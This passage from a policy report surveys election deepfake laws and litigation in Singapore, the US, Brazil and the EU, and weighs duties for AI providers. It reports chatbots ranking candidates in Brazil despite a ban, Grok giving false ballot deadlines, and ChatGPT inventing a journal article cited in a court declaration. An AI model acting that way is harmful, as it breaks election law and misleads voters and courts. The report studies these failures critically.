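The main objection is about who decides. Singapore's existing law on online falsehoods, POFMA, lets a minister order corrections or have content blocked, and critics have long argued that politicians should not rule on what is false. In May 2024, the opposition MP He Ting Ru asked what a candidate could do about a deepfake released on polling day or on Cooling-Off Day, Singapore's silence period, and a minister pointed to POFMA, according to Leader of the Opposition's *Recourse for political candidates affected by deepfake or fake news* (2024).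 ELIONA moves the decision to a civil servant. *Elections in the era of deepfakes?*, an article in the governing party's magazine, Petir, presents this as proof that the country's institutions are impartial. But Singapore's Elections Department is part of the Prime Minister's Office, and the Prime Minister leads a party standing for election.

This is less worrying under ELIONA than under POFMA because the Returning Officer has to decide only whether a candidate said some words, not whether a claim about housing policy is true, and the candidate has usually given evidence under threat of a heavy penalty. It would still be better if a court reviewed the orders within a day or two, since nobody can repair the harm after the vote if an official wrongly removes a real recording in the last week.

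The ban first applied from 15 April 2025, when the President issued the writ, until polling closed on 3 May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2025). Connected to India's *Singapore General Elections* reports that AI videos about the election appeared on TikTok from the first day. Teo said afterwards that most of the AI content had been light-hearted, and credited users who quickly flagged suspicious posts. This is a minister's impression of her own law, and it credits the public. Requests from candidates and orders from the Returning Officer would be better evidence. Eighteen quiet days in one small country can't show whether the law deterred anyone.

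### California's two laws in court

The United States has no federal law on election deepfakes. By June 2026, 31 states had their own, according to a count cited in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Of these, 28 require disclosure, and in many of them a fabricated advertisement can stay on air if it carries a warning about AI. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some fakes even with a warning.

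On 17 September 2024, California's governor signed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2655 gave large platforms 72 hours to remove a deepfake after it was reported, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. AB 2839 targeted those who distributed deepfakes from 120 days before an election to, in some cases, 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*.

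Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies as "Mr Reagan", sued over both laws on the day the governor signed them. In July 2024 he had posted a video in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice said she was "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was parody. On 2 October a federal judge, John Mendez, stopped California from enforcing AB 2839, fifteen days after it took effect and a month before the presidential election.

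Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), Mendez held that Section 230 overrides AB 2655, and he permanently barred California from enforcing the state law against X and the video site Rumble. He did not need to rule on the free-speech arguments. If other courts agree, no American state can give platforms a takedown deadline like India's, however short the election period, unless Congress changes Section 230.

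The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California considered whether AB 2839 violated free-speech rights in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*, dated 29 August 2025. Mendez reasoned that the law singled out speech by its subject. It also punished fakes that might harm a candidate but not those that might help, which American courts treat as taking sides, and it let candidates post labelled fakes of themselves while barring other people from posting them. Any of these features triggers strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the means that restrict speech least.

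California passed the first half of that test. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, and mentioned the robocall in Biden's cloned voice. It failed the second half, for several reasons:

- Defamation, privacy and copyright law already give victims a remedy.
- Almost anyone who received a fake could sue, so the law invited malicious cases.
- The label that it demanded for parody would have filled the whole screen in many videos and would "kill the joke".
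- The key phrases were too vague. Asked at the hearing whether the law covered the Harris video, the state's own lawyer would not take a position.

California's expert argued that false content spreads too fast for officials to rebut it. Mendez preferred the other side's evidence that X's Community Notes and its chatbot, Grok, already offered fact-checking on a large scale. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because a year earlier Grok had given voters false ballot deadlines, which X took ten days to correct.

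Mendez did not discuss the 120-day window in the order and gave the restriction no extra tolerance for being temporary. In the Bowman case, by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights allowed states more room to limit speech before a vote.

Mendez suggested that a narrower law might survive. California could limit it to false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or to lies that actually intimidate or obstruct voters, or let only candidates who suffered harm sue. In 2015, South Africa's Constitutional Court had similarly singled out lies about the mechanics of voting.

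His order protects only the people who sued. California appealed in September 2025, and an opposing brief filed in March 2026 defends the ruling on Section 230, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by Kohls's lawyers. In January 2026 another federal judge struck down Hawaii's ban on recklessly distributing deceptive election advertisements, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).

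### Minnesota's law, still undecided

Kohls also sued over Minnesota's ban, with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. The courts refused to halt the law immediately, but no judge has ruled on whether it is constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces the appeal court's reasoning of 9 February 2026. The court noted that a deepfake under the statute must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. Kohls labels his videos as parody, so it found that the law does not threaten him and he has no right to sue. Franson could sue because her post carried no label, but she had waited sixteen months to do so and had voted for the law herself.

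On this reading, the same video can be lawful in one post and arguably criminal in another. It also means that a parodist in Minnesota can avoid liability by labeling the video, although the statute has no exception for parody.

An expert for the state's defence, who argued that free speech alone could not counter deepfakes, cited a journal article that does not exist. ChatGPT had invented it, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), and the trial judge threw out the expert's declaration.

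X brought its own case against Minnesota's law in 2025 and has fared worse than in California. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that the judge rejected X's Section 230 claim without deciding its free-speech claim. That December she also held that X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. Because Minnesota's law applies to whoever spreads the fake, rather than naming platforms as California's did, it is harder for a platform to show that it might be prosecuted. The state's attorney general has since asked the court to dismiss X's amended claim on the same ground, as Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports.

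Minnesota's law has remained in force through the 2024 and 2026 elections without a court ruling on its merits, so campaigns are unsure whether a candidate could lose office over a deepfake video.

### The 2026 midterms

By early September 2026, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found at least 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI in that election cycle, backed by almost $80 million. About seven in ten had no AI disclosure, the Kansas Press Association reports. The total includes uses that deceive nobody and advertisements in states without a law, so it does not measure violations. Even so, labelling was still not the norm after four years of new statutes.

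The laws also did not cover some of the most important races. Louisiana's, passed in June 2026, sets a penalty of up to two years in prison for leaving out a warning if the advertisement harms a candidate's reputation or deceives voters, but it excludes candidates for federal office. It would therefore not require a warning on an advertisement from the state's Republican primary for U.S. Senate earlier that year, which showed a candidate busing undocumented immigrants to polling places.

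Walker (2026) surveyed the disputes on 2 October, a month before the vote, in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*. In Texas, the Democratic state legislator Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint against her opponent, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, over AI advertisements his campaign had run. They showed her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". Patrick's campaign removed the advertisements and called them "obvious parody".

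The case depended partly on how to count the 30 days in the Texas law. The ordinary reading counts back from election day. Goodwin argued for counting back from the start of early voting, which in Texas opens about two weeks before election day. Her argument has some support in the purpose of the rule, since on the ordinary reading many Texans vote after little more than two weeks of protection. But the Texas law is a criminal statute, and courts don't normally extend those beyond their wording. Minnesota addressed the problem of early voters in 2024 by extending its ban to the whole absentee voting period.

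Elsewhere, candidates resorted to cease-and-desist letters. In Wisconsin, the Republican congressman Derrick Van Orden posted a fake in which his opponent, Rebecca Cooke, said she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". Her lawyers sent him a letter, and he answered with an AI video of a duck shouting "cease and desist". In North Carolina, a Democratic challenger sent a similar letter, although the state had no law on election deepfakes.

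In Montana, a federal judge barred the state on 16 September from enforcing its law against a political committee called Accountability in State Government, for much the same reasons as in California. The committee had altered photos of candidates in its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's campaign regulator opened an investigation, but he had said he would dismiss the complaints before the judge ruled. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a lawyer's case tracker, notes that the order protects only the committee and its treasurer. Seven weeks before the election, one group in Montana was therefore free to use AI-made advertisements (Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*), while its rivals still had to obey the statute.

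Walker's survey lists complaints, letters and one withdrawn set of advertisements, but no charges. Any charge filed after the survey was very unlikely to reach a verdict before 3 November. The laws may have made some campaigns more cautious, and Patrick's withdrawal of the advertisements could be an example, though bad publicity would explain it equally well.

Most states rely on labels, which do some good when campaigns use them. The Kansas Press Association summarizes two experiments with 7,579 Americans in which people who saw warnings on misleading AI images were less likely to believe the posts. But a label that only identified the image as AI-made barely changed their willingness to share it.

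### Punishing the lie or the tool

On the day of the midterms, Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, argued that some of the state laws would probably fail because they aimed at the wrong target or were too broad. A narrow legal definition of AI lets a forger switch tools, while a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. Powers Gardner and Cleland proposed punishing specific acts, whatever tools were used: lying about when and how to vote, impersonating candidates or officials, faking endorsements, and hiding who paid. Prosecutors would have to prove intent to deceive. The rules would apply just before voting, when there is least time to reply, and would bind candidates, committees and paid consultants rather than everyone who shares a clip.

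They use Texas as their model because its 2019 law is narrow and still stands. They concede that nobody has challenged that law the way Kohls challenged California's, and that a Texas court struck down a broader provision next to it. Their list also includes impersonating candidates and faking endorsements, which Mendez's suggestions did not mention.

The reply is that a punishment months after the vote does nothing for the voters whom the fake misled. The New Hampshire robocall illustrates the problem. Prosecutors used existing laws against voter suppression and impersonation, much as Powers Gardner and Cleland would want. The jury acquitted the consultant seventeen months after the calls, after his lawyers argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. A clearer statute might have led to a conviction, but the verdict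 would not have come any sooner.

A fixed window doesn't solve this, because the law treats a forgery posted on the last evening the same as one posted on the first. It can also leave out the riskiest moment. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that during California's June 2026 primary, people used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting and allege fraud. The South Korean, Singaporean and Minnesotan bans all end when voting does, before there is any such footage to alter. The California law that Mendez struck down covered that gap by extending 60 days after the vote.

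Officials can act against election deepfakes fastest when they don't have to wait for a trial. South Korea's commission and Singapore's Returning Officer have that power, but an American official who tried to use it would face Section 230 challenges from platforms and First Amendment challenges from speakers. Maryland's law of May 2026 goes about as far as an American state safely can. It requires the state's top election administrator to publicly correct false information about voting that has been credibly reported. The administrator can also ask a court to order the information removed, though not by a service that only hosts other people's posts. The correction requirement is the part most likely to survive a challenge because it restricts nobody's speech. But a correction only helps voters who hear it before they vote, and the requirement doesn't cover fakes about what a candidate believes.

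## What happened where the law put election duties on platforms and AI services?

In 2024 Brazil and the European Union placed election duties on the companies themselves. Brazil used detailed rules written by a court, and the EU used a general duty to reduce risks, backed by large fines.

### Why a Brazilian court writes election rules

Brazil has a separate branch of the judiciary for elections. It registers voters and candidates, runs the voting machines, counts the votes and judges disputes. The Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which has seven judges, heads this branch. The Electoral Code of 1965 lets the TSE issue instructions for carrying out the law. The Elections Law of 1997 requires it to issue them by 5 March of an election year and to regulate online campaigning. *Construindo Consensos*, a technical note from the law school IDP, places the 2024 rules on AI within this rule-making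 power. IDP is not a neutral observer, since one of its founders, the Supreme Court judge Gilmar Mendes, later contributed to the 2026 rules.

The 1997 law also bars the TSE's instructions from restricting rights or creating penalties that the statute lacks. Critics have argued ever since about whether the TSE respects that limit. Like India's election authority, the TSE both writes and applies the rules, but it does so as a court, with published votes and dissents.

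### What the TSE required in 2024

The TSE adopted its first full set of AI rules in February 2024, for that October's municipal elections. Its *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) changed the standing rules on campaign advertising in four main ways.

- Campaigns must label AI-made material and name the technology used. The label comes at the start of a recording, as a watermark on an image, and on every page of printed matter. Retouching, logos and the usual montages of a candidate beside an ally need no label. A campaign may run a chatbot or avatar if it says so, but may not pretend that the voter is talking to the candidate.
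- Nobody may use synthetic audio or video of a person to help or harm a candidacy. The ban covers living, dead and fictitious people, and it applies even if the person consented.
- A candidate who breaks the ban can lose their registration or, after winning, their office.
- Platforms share civil and administrative liability if, during the election period, they fail to take down certain content at once. The list includes grave falsehoods about the voting process, threats against election staff, hate speech and unlabelled synthetic content.

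The last rule was the boldest because it applies without a court order. Brazil's general internet law of 2014 made platforms liable for users' posts only after they had ignored such an order. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that provision partly unconstitutional, and it expressly allowed for the TSE's election rules.

The labelling rule and the deepfake ban also apply to political content outside the campaign. Platforms that sell political advertising must keep a searchable public record of those ads every year.

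### The municipal elections of October 2024

More than 5,500 Brazilian municipalities voted in October 2024, and the courts ruled on few deepfakes. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reports 403 decisions on deepfakes since 2020, counted by an IDP research centre and the legal database Jusbrasil. If the 356% rise is measured against 2024, the courts made at most about 70 of these decisions that year. A decision may be a removal order, a fine or a dismissal, so the count does not show how often the complainant won.

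Two days before the vote, Pablo Marçal, a candidate for mayor of São Paulo, posted the most notorious fake of the campaign, a forged medical report saying that his rival Guilherme Boulos had used cocaine. The forgery was possible without AI. The next day an electoral judge ordered the posts removed and the court suspended Marçal's Instagram account for 48 hours. Marçal narrowly missed the run-off. The Brazilian authorities acted much faster than the South African or Indian authorities did against any prominent politician, and they relied on the ordinary rule against false claims.

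The advertising rules gave platforms 60 days to build a record showing each political advertisement's content, price, payer and audience in real time. The TSE defined political content to include anything about elections, parties, officeholders, government proposals, bills or voting rights, however the platform itself classified it. In response, Google announced in April 2024 that it would stop accepting political advertisements in Brazil from May. Meta continued to sell them. Google's decision complied with the law, but it gave voters no information about advertisements on Google and left campaigns with one less place to buy them. Google and Meta both later stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU, before a regulation on political advertising took full effect there in October 2025.

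X was blocked in Brazil during the first round of voting. The Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes ordered the block on 30 August, after X defied orders to suspend accounts and would not name a legal representative in the country. It lasted until 8 October, two days after the vote. Brazil was able to make a foreign company comply, which most election authorities cannot do, but it did so by cutting off millions of users who had broken no rule, in the middle of a campaign.

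### The duty on chatbots in 2026

For the general election of October 2026, the TSE extended its rules beyond campaigns and platforms to the makers of chatbots. It unanimously approved *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) on 2 March. Under the new text, providers of AI systems may not rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties, even if the user asks. Their systems may not give opinions, state a preference or favour anyone "directly or indirectly", and may not produce sexual images of candidates. The rapporteur, Kassio Nunes Marques, said the aim was to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote.

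From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, the resolution also bars everyone from publishing new AI content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labelled. South Korea and Singapore also have fixed-period bans, but this one requires platforms to remove the material on their own initiative. The changes also require platforms to take down copies of a post that a court has already ruled on, without a new order. If a plaintiff would find it too hard to prove manipulation, a judge can make the defendant show how the content was made and that it is true.

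Platforms must also file a compliance plan with measurable indicators for each duty, including the one on chatbots. But the resolution's only consequence for not filing a plan is that the company cannot get accredited to sell political advertising. That matters to Meta but not to a chatbot maker that doesn't sell political ads. The paragraph on chatbots sets no penalty of its own.

### Did the chatbots obey?

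The best evidence comes from the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), which tested seven chatbots in March 2026, before the resolution, and again in May. For the second round, the researchers opened a new free account on each service and asked twelve questions, each in a fresh conversation (ITS Rio, *Boca de IA*, 2026). They asked whom to vote for, who was the best candidate for president or for governor in five states, and who would be best on crime, health and the economy. They counted any ordering of candidates as ranking, whatever its basis.

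| Chatbot | Answers that ranked candidates, March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

The average rose after the ban, but Meta AI accounts for all of the increase. It refused election questions in March, but Meta replaced the underlying model in April, and by May every answer contained a list or table of candidates. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. The scores also appear to be based on only about eleven answers per chatbot, so a single answer moves a score by nine points. The ban seems to have made no visible difference in its first two months, except perhaps at DeepSeek, which began telling users to consult the TSE.

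The test's broad definition covers very different answers. Claude declined to name a best candidate, then summarised the polls with the leader first. Grok, asked about crime, gave a "practical recommendation" to consider Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best record. Perplexity called Tarcísio de Freitas the strongest name for governor of São Paulo, citing odds from Polymarket, a betting site whose election contracts Brazil had banned a month earlier. Grok's answer breaks the rule on almost any reading, but Claude's might not, and ITS Rio acknowledged that there was no settled case law.

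Reporters and campaigners found much the same. In April, AFP's reporters could still get chatbots to answer the question "who is the best candidate?", according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). ITS Rio's fourth round, in August, covered the governors' races in every state, and the chatbots ranked politicians in 90% of cases, according to Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026). That round asked about more contests than the earlier ones, so the figure does not prove that the chatbots' behaviour got worse. In a study by Ekō, the group that had tested Meta's advertising checks in India, chatbots gave wrong election information and some suggested candidates, as Lopes (2026) reported in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*. Her newspaper's own test found differences between the services.

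Outright endorsements seem to have been rarer by the last week before the 4 October vote. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, describes a survey by the Brazilian university FGV in which the chatbots avoided recommending anyone. When an answer named both President Lula and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, Lula came first 98.7% of the time. Caparroz notes that this order does not indicate a political preference. A chatbot that follows the polls or begins with the incumbent would produce the same order. Naming Lula first may still count as "prioritising" him under the resolution. The TSE could have solved this by telling providers to use a random order, since any list of candidates has to start with someone.

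The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) reported on 27 September that chatbots mostly got the election facts right but still cast doubt on the voting machines, and that the TSE saw little reason to worry. In August, Nascimento (2026) had noted in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* that there were no public tests to check whether chatbots obeyed the ban. Federal prosecutors did put ITS Rio's report in a case file. The rule was still stricter than anything the companies had promised in 2024, but for most of the campaign outsiders could show breaches of it in an afternoon.

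### The avatar of Jair Bolsonaro

The TSE was more active against campaigns. In August 2026 it held that a court can intervene when synthetic images are likely to mislead voters and carry no clear label (TSE, 2026). By the start of September, more than 50 cases over such things as faked endorsements and invented polls depended on how the TSE would interpret its own deepfake ban, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

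The test case concerned an AI-made video shown at the party convention that nominated Flávio Bolsonaro, in which his father, the former president Jair Bolsonaro, appeared to support him. Lula's coalition asked for urgent action, arguing that the video was a banned deepfake and an illegal early start to the campaign. The TSE refused the request on 1 September by four votes to three. According to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026), content now counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real recording, and the ban covers only electoral advertising, a point the judges decided by five votes to two. An endorsement at a convention does not become advertising merely because the party streams it online.

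The first condition is sensible, because the 2024 text would have applied to a cartoon, and a realism test brings Brazil closer to the laws of Singapore and Minnesota. The second opens a gap, because a party can show a synthetic endorsement at a streamed event and let supporters share it. The timing was also poor, since parties learned what the rule meant two weeks into the official campaign, which had started on 16 August. The vote did not simply follow political lines. Jair Bolsonaro had appointed two of the four judges in the majority to the Supreme Court, but Lula had appointed a third, Dias Toffoli.

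### The European duty to reduce election risks

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a general duty to manage risks, including those to elections. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Each must assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that its service creates, including risks to electoral processes, and take reasonable and effective measures against them. Independent auditors check compliance, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

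On 26 March 2024, ten weeks before the European Parliament elections, the Commission published guidelines that turned this duty into steps:

1. Before the vote, companies should set up a team for the election with knowledge of the country and its languages. They should direct users to official voting information, label political advertisements, and adjust recommendation systems so that deceptive content does not go viral. The measures should be working one to six months ahead.
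2. During the election period, companies should have a plan for incidents that could affect turnout or the result, with fast contact to authorities, fact-checkers and civil society groups.
3. Afterwards, they should keep the measures in place for at least a month, review how well they worked and publish a version of the review.

Under the guidelines' section on generative AI, services that can create deceptive content should watermark it, test their systems for election misuse before the vote, base answers about voting on official sources, and warn users that answers may be wrong. Platforms that only spread such content should label it clearly.

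The guidelines are not binding in themselves, but a company that takes a different approach must be able to show the Commission that its own measures work equally well. Under the Munich accord, companies had no such burden, and the public had to guess how well their measures worked. Unlike Brazil's resolution, the guidelines don't specify what a chatbot may answer, which makes them easier to defend but harder to enforce.

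### Stress tests and questions to Microsoft

On 24 April 2024 the Commission ran a stress test with platforms, national regulators and civil society groups. They worked through invented incidents, including deepfakes and coordinated manipulation, to see whether the right people could reach one another in time. Germany's regulator held a similar exercise on 31 January 2025, three weeks before the national election. Such exercises give regulators and companies the regular contact that party codes depend on. Participation was voluntary, and an exercise with fictional posts cannot show how many real posts a company would miss.

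The Commission also used its power to demand information. On 14 March 2024 it asked Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X how they were handling the risks of generative AI, such as invented answers and viral deepfakes. In late 2023 the research groups AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch had already found factual errors in about a third of the Bing chatbot's answers on elections in Germany and Switzerland.

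Microsoft's reply left out material on its Copilot chatbot and its image generator, so on 17 May the Commission sent a binding demand, under threat of fines of up to 1% of annual turnover. The deadline was 27 May, and voting began on 6 June. The Commission opened no formal case over Bing that year, but it could compel a provider to hand over internal documents during a campaign, whereas Senator Warner in the United States could only write letters.

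### TikTok and Romania's annulled election

The European rules faced their hardest test in Romania. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been in single figures in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election with 23%. He had declared no campaign spending, and much of his support had built up on TikTok. Intelligence documents that the president declassified on 4 December described about 25,000 accounts that became highly active two weeks before the vote, and a single user who had paid about $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election while Romanians abroad were already voting. It cited undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI.

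On 5 December the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its data on European elections, and on 17 December it opened formal proceedings. The case concerns whether TikTok reduced the risk that networks of fake accounts would exploit its recommendation system, and how it handled paid political content, which its own policies ban.

The evidence has since become less clear. In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported, citing the tax authority, that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu. In January 2025 the Venice Commission advised that courts should annul elections only in very exceptional circumstances, and not on the basis of classified intelligence alone. The authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025.

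In early 2026, more than a year after opening proceedings against TikTok, the Commission had still not published preliminary findings, the stage at which it tells a company what it thinks went wrong. TikTok had settled a separate case, about its advertising archive, by making binding commitments in December 2025. The formal procedure is too slow to do more than punish or deter in elections, so the useful step was the order to preserve data, which took days.

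### Which AI providers the rules reach

The two systems leave out different companies.

| Service | Brazil, 2026 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot built into a large platform or search engine | Covered | Covered, as part of the larger service |
| Stand-alone chatbot | Covered, whatever its size | Only if the Commission designates it |
| Separate image or voice generator | Covered by a few bans, such as sexual images of candidates | Outside the strict rules |
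| Model that users download and run | No provider in a position to comply | Outside the strict rules |

In 2024, the Digital Services Act's strictest rules covered Copilot in Bing but not ChatGPT, which had far more users. OpenAI later reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold for those rules. The Commission said it was considering whether to designate the service as a very large search engine, and was still considering it in early 2026. Designation would require election risk assessments and audits. It would not affect the voice-cloning companies that performed badly in the 2024 tests, because they are too small, but they do fall under the AI Act's year-round duty to mark synthetic content.

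### The charge of censorship

In Brazil, some of the serious criticism comes from people who want regulation. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, written for the free-expression group ARTIGO 19 and two Brazilian research groups, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) see important advances in the new rules. But they object to the reversed burden of proof, the removal of accounts, and provider liability that fits poorly with Supreme Court decisions. Shared liability, like India's short deadline, encourages platforms to delete doubtful posts. The US government made a cruder version of this criticism in July 2025, when it imposed sanctions on Moraes, accusing him of censorship. It lifted them that December.

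Nunes Marques answered in his vote that the changes were not a package of measures to threaten and punish participants in the election. The text contains safeguards. Courts may remove an account only if it is proven to be fake or automated and offends repeatedly. If they suspend any other account, they must set an end date. Platforms must tell users why they removed a post and let them appeal. But a user who asks a court to restore a post must show that it was lawful, and a small campaign or an ordinary voter can rarely do that before polling day.

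Critics accuse European authorities of exerting undue pressure over elections and online speech. In February 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said that Romania had cancelled an election on the "flimsy suspicions" of an intelligence agency. That July a report by Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee called the Digital Services Act a tool of global censorship, and in December the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner in charge of the Act, from entering the country. Critics could point to a public letter about the Act that Breton sent Elon Musk in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The Commission said afterwards that Breton had not cleared the letter with his colleagues.

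The Commission replies that the Act protects free expression, does not define what is illegal, and does not let Brussels order the removal of lawful posts. The text of the Act supports this, and the TikTok case is consistent with it, since the case concerns recommendation systems and advertising rather than any particular video. A Romanian court, not the Commission, annulled the vote. The Act's weakness is that its enforcer, the Commission, is a political body that can open a case against a platform during a campaign and leave it open for years without giving its reasons. Ofcom, by contrast, is independent of the politicians whose coverage it judges.

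## Which parts of a conduct code could work for AI providers, and should the duties be temporary?

Parties obey conduct codes mainly because they want to stay recognised and on the ballot, because they will face the same authority at the next election, and because a scandal hurts most just before a vote. An AI company has no place on the ballot, so other pressures would have to make it comply. How well those pressures can work depends on the kind of company. A provider that runs its own chatbot or image generator can change it quickly, and a platform can remove a post or slow its spread. The publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the publisher's control, can do almost nothing after release.

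### What each kind of company stands to lose

The nearest equivalent to a party's recognition is a legal privilege that a company needs to do business. In India, platforms have a legal shield against liability for what their users post, and they risk losing it if they miss the three-hour takedown deadline, as Bordoloi (2026) explained in *The 3-Hour Countdown* on the day the rules took effect. The Election Commission of India (ECI) has avoided withdrawing a party's recognition, but the Kerala police orders showed that platforms can't count on such restraint.

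A chatbot maker may have no such protection to lose, because its own product writes the answers. Fines and binding requests for information, like the one the European Commission sent Microsoft in 2024, suit it better. An authority can use them during a campaign without cutting voters off from a service.

The prospect of the next election puts less pressure on AI providers than on parties. A large provider is involved in far more elections than any party, but each authority deals with it only once every few years. Authorities could increase the pressure by pooling their records, so that each would know if a company had ignored reports in another country. The EU comes closest to this, since one enforcer covers the elections of 27 countries.

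Publicity has worked on AI companies, though slowly. X took ten days to correct Grok's false ballot deadlines, and Midjourney announced its ban on pictures of Biden and Trump only after a critical report. Users also exert some commercial pressure, but it seems mild. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which some people were given a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinions. They were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, but they sent about as many messages as the other participants.

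Legal rules for open-weight models have to apply before release. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), a policy proposal published soon after the fake Biden robocall, would make companies throughout the supply chain liable, so that malicious users could reach deepfake tools only through services that companies run and monitor. The proposal would work largely by stopping the open release of such tools, which would also take them away from researchers and small campaigns. It could not recall copies already downloaded, and a publisher abroad might ignore it.

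| What makes a party comply | Provider of a hosted AI service | Platform | Publisher of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Fines and compulsory questions | Fines, or loss of its legal shield | Liability at release, little afterwards |
| The next election | Many elections, but usually a different authority | The same, with some standing contacts | Matters only if it plans another release |
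| Publicity before the vote | Users and business customers can leave | Weak if the owner does not care | Weak, because investigators can rarely tell which model made a fake |

### The case for temporary duties

A year-round ban on publishing new AI images of politicians, even labelled ones, would stop a lot of satire and harmless campaigning. Brazil's ban starts three days before the vote, which makes it much easier to defend.

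Time limits also make agreement easier. India's central government agreed to let the Model Code of Conduct (MCC) start early, in a deal that limited how early it would ordinarily start. Twenty technology companies signed the Munich accord, which had an end date, and they do not appear to have renewed it. Britain's Electoral Commission suggested in January 2025 that platforms require labels on AI-modified content during election periods, according to the fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026). A year-round requirement would meet more resistance.

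The third advantage is that temporary duties are easier to staff. South Korea's election authority had 440 people looking for deepfakes before the June 2026 vote, and no country is likely to pay for that every month. A company can put people who speak the language and know the candidates on call for six weeks, but it would struggle to keep such a team permanently for every country it serves.

### The case against

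Many safeguards need more time than an election period allows. Companies train and test a model for months before they release it. The European Commission's guidelines ask for election measures to be working one to six months before the vote, but a British general election can come at short notice. Companies can more easily change the filters around a model. Stability AI, for example, began blocking pictures of politicians two weeks before the American election. But publishers can't switch on filters for open-weight models that people run on their own laptops.

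Material made before the election period stays online, like the BJP's AI video in Assam, which appeared six months too early for the MCC to apply. Long before anyone announces an election, campaigns can also shape the web pages that chatbots draw on, a practice called generative engine optimisation.

Then there is the number of elections. Assume that the world holds sixty national elections a year, that each has an election period of 45 days, and that they are spread evenly. The number of periods open on an average day is then

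60 × 45 / 365 = 7.4

so about seven countries would be in an election period at any moment. The assumptions are rough, but relaxing them does not help the case for temporary duties. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, expected more than 100 national elections in 2025, which would raise the average to about twelve. If the sixty elections fell on random dates instead of being spread evenly, a day with no period open would come about once in seven years. State and local votes add more. In India alone, seven states are due to vote between February and December 2027, according to Nanjappa (2026), in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls*.

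A provider could still turn duties on country by country. This makes sense for chatbots, because people asking where to vote are usually in the country holding the election. It makes much less sense for image and voice generators. A forger can fake a candidate in one country while working from another, so a safeguard based on the user's location would miss the foreign operations that worry governments most. ElevenLabs had a similar gap when it blocked cloned voices of American and British politicians but not those of European leaders.

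British law limits foreign campaigners to £700 of spending on an election, but only during the regulated period before the vote. Full Fact wants the limit to apply all the time, since a foreign advertiser can avoid it by buying ads before the period begins.

### Three hours, and a fake recording in Slovakia

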